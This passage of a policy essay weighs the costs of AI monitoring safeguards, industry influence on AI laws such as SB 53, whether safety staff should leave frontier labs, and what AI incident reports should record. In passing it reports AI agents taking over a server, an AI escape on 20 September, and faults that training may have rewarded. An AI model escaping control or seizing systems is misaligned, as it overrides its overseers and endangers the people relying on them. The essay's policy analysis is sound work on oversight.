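OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the 20 percent surcharge for OpenAI's expanded monitoring applied to all of a company's research computing, Gan's formula implies that his 18-month race would take roughly 19 months. An extra month could matter to a company with a rival close behind, but noticing that agents have taken over a server is worth that delay.

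Smaller developers may find the cost harder to bear. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules OpenAI wants could become a "moat" around established firms but might also be necessary. SB 53 partly addresses this concern, because its main duties fall on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The original FRONTIER Act also scaled its requirements to a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

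Another danger is that companies will write the rules for their own convenience. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. A New York legislator told the news site Axios (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026) that tech companies have long paid lobbyists to work against the positions they take in public.

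A rule that a company proposes should not be rejected for that reason alone, but judged by whether it would have stopped a known incident and would bind the company itself. OpenAI's request for compulsory monitoring meets this standard because the monitoring would have covered OpenAI's own hacking tests.

Secret rules are harder to protect from industry capture. The federal government has kept its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models private, and smaller AI companies have complained, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally or whether a company got them to change a limit.

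Another problem is that rivals may not comply. Many Americans fear that a national slowdown would give China the lead. Some experts told Nolan that a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides, could solve this. Such efforts have a mixed record. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but the plan had failed within a year.

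This objection applies mainly to limits on speed, which achieve much less if only one company keeps them. Sealing a test environment or stopping a run after a severe alarm protects a company's own systems and takes little time, so the company has reason to do both whatever its rivals do.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies. His essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He wants people to help organisations without shareholders, including LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He therefore has an interest in where they go, which he discloses.

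Two former Anthropic employees support parts of his case. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), who was leaving for METR, says competition makes every company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says people who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. If Zarkesh is right, hiring more people who care about safety will not necessarily make a company more cautious.

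Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", chiefly the information and resources that insiders have. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a large funder of AI safety work for a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's models. An outside critic can object to a model's behavior but cannot change its training. One participant in an older forum exchange, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked…*, accepted that researchers should avoid purely ceremonial jobs if they have better options, but doubted that company safety research is ceremonial. The participant also saw value in having some researchers who know what the companies are doing.

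The earlier forecast can be used to compare the two choices. Every rise of 0.1 in the probability that a developer is careless adds 0.04 to its chance of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team's departure causes a 0.1 rise at its old company. If its members join an outside evaluator and lower the probability of carelessness by 0.05 at each of three companies, they reduce the chance of failure by 0.02 at each. The total reduction of 0.06 is larger than the 0.04 increase at the old company, so leaving was worthwhile. If the evaluator gets proper access to only one company, the reduction is only 0.02, and leaving made things worse.

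So Bengio's advice would be better if outsiders had legal access to the companies' records. Until they do, whether an employee should stay depends largely on the job. Someone with the authority to stop a run may be very hard to replace, and OpenAI's response to the escape of 20 September depended on people who were willing to stop work. An employee has less reason to stay if their objections have not changed a decision in a year. Resigning also deprives the company of that person's work, but a single resignation rarely slows it much, and a company that replaces cautious staff with less cautious ones may become worse.

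### What an incident report should record

To distinguish the effects of developer practice from those of technical difficulty, an incident report needs to cover what the AI system did, what people knew and decided, and what happened when they tried to fix the fault.

| What to record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| When staff noticed something, whom they told, and who decided to continue | Whether the company lacked a warning or overruled one |
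| How many similar alarms staff received that month, and how many were harmless | Whether the decision looks careless only in hindsight |
| Which checks existed, what they cost, and who left them out and why | Whether a known safeguard would have detected or contained the fault |
| Planned and actual test lengths, changes to the release date, and messages that mention a rival | Whether a competitor, a revenue target or poor organisation cut the checks |
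| Whether training had rewarded similar behaviour | How the fault arose |
| Attempts to train the fault away, with failure rates before and after, including on unfamiliar tasks | Whether known training methods could have prevented it |
| How often the company skipped the same checks before uneventful launches | Whether skipping them made a difference |

Knowing how many similar alarms were harmless would change how people judge OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test run. If staff received 200 that month and 198 were harmless, the decision looks like a normal attempt to cope with too many warnings, and the company needed better alarms. If they received four and two were real, the decision looks reckless.

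Companies will not publish all of this, and some of it would help attackers. They could give investigators the full report and publish a shorter version, which the investigators would confirm is not misleading.

The 15-day deadline in SB 53 suits an urgent warning but is too short for developers to report the most informative item, the results of the attempted repair. OpenAI needed more than five weeks to publish its technical report on the July attack, and retraining a model and testing it on unfamiliar tasks can take months. A reporting law should therefore require a second report with those results, perhaps six months later.
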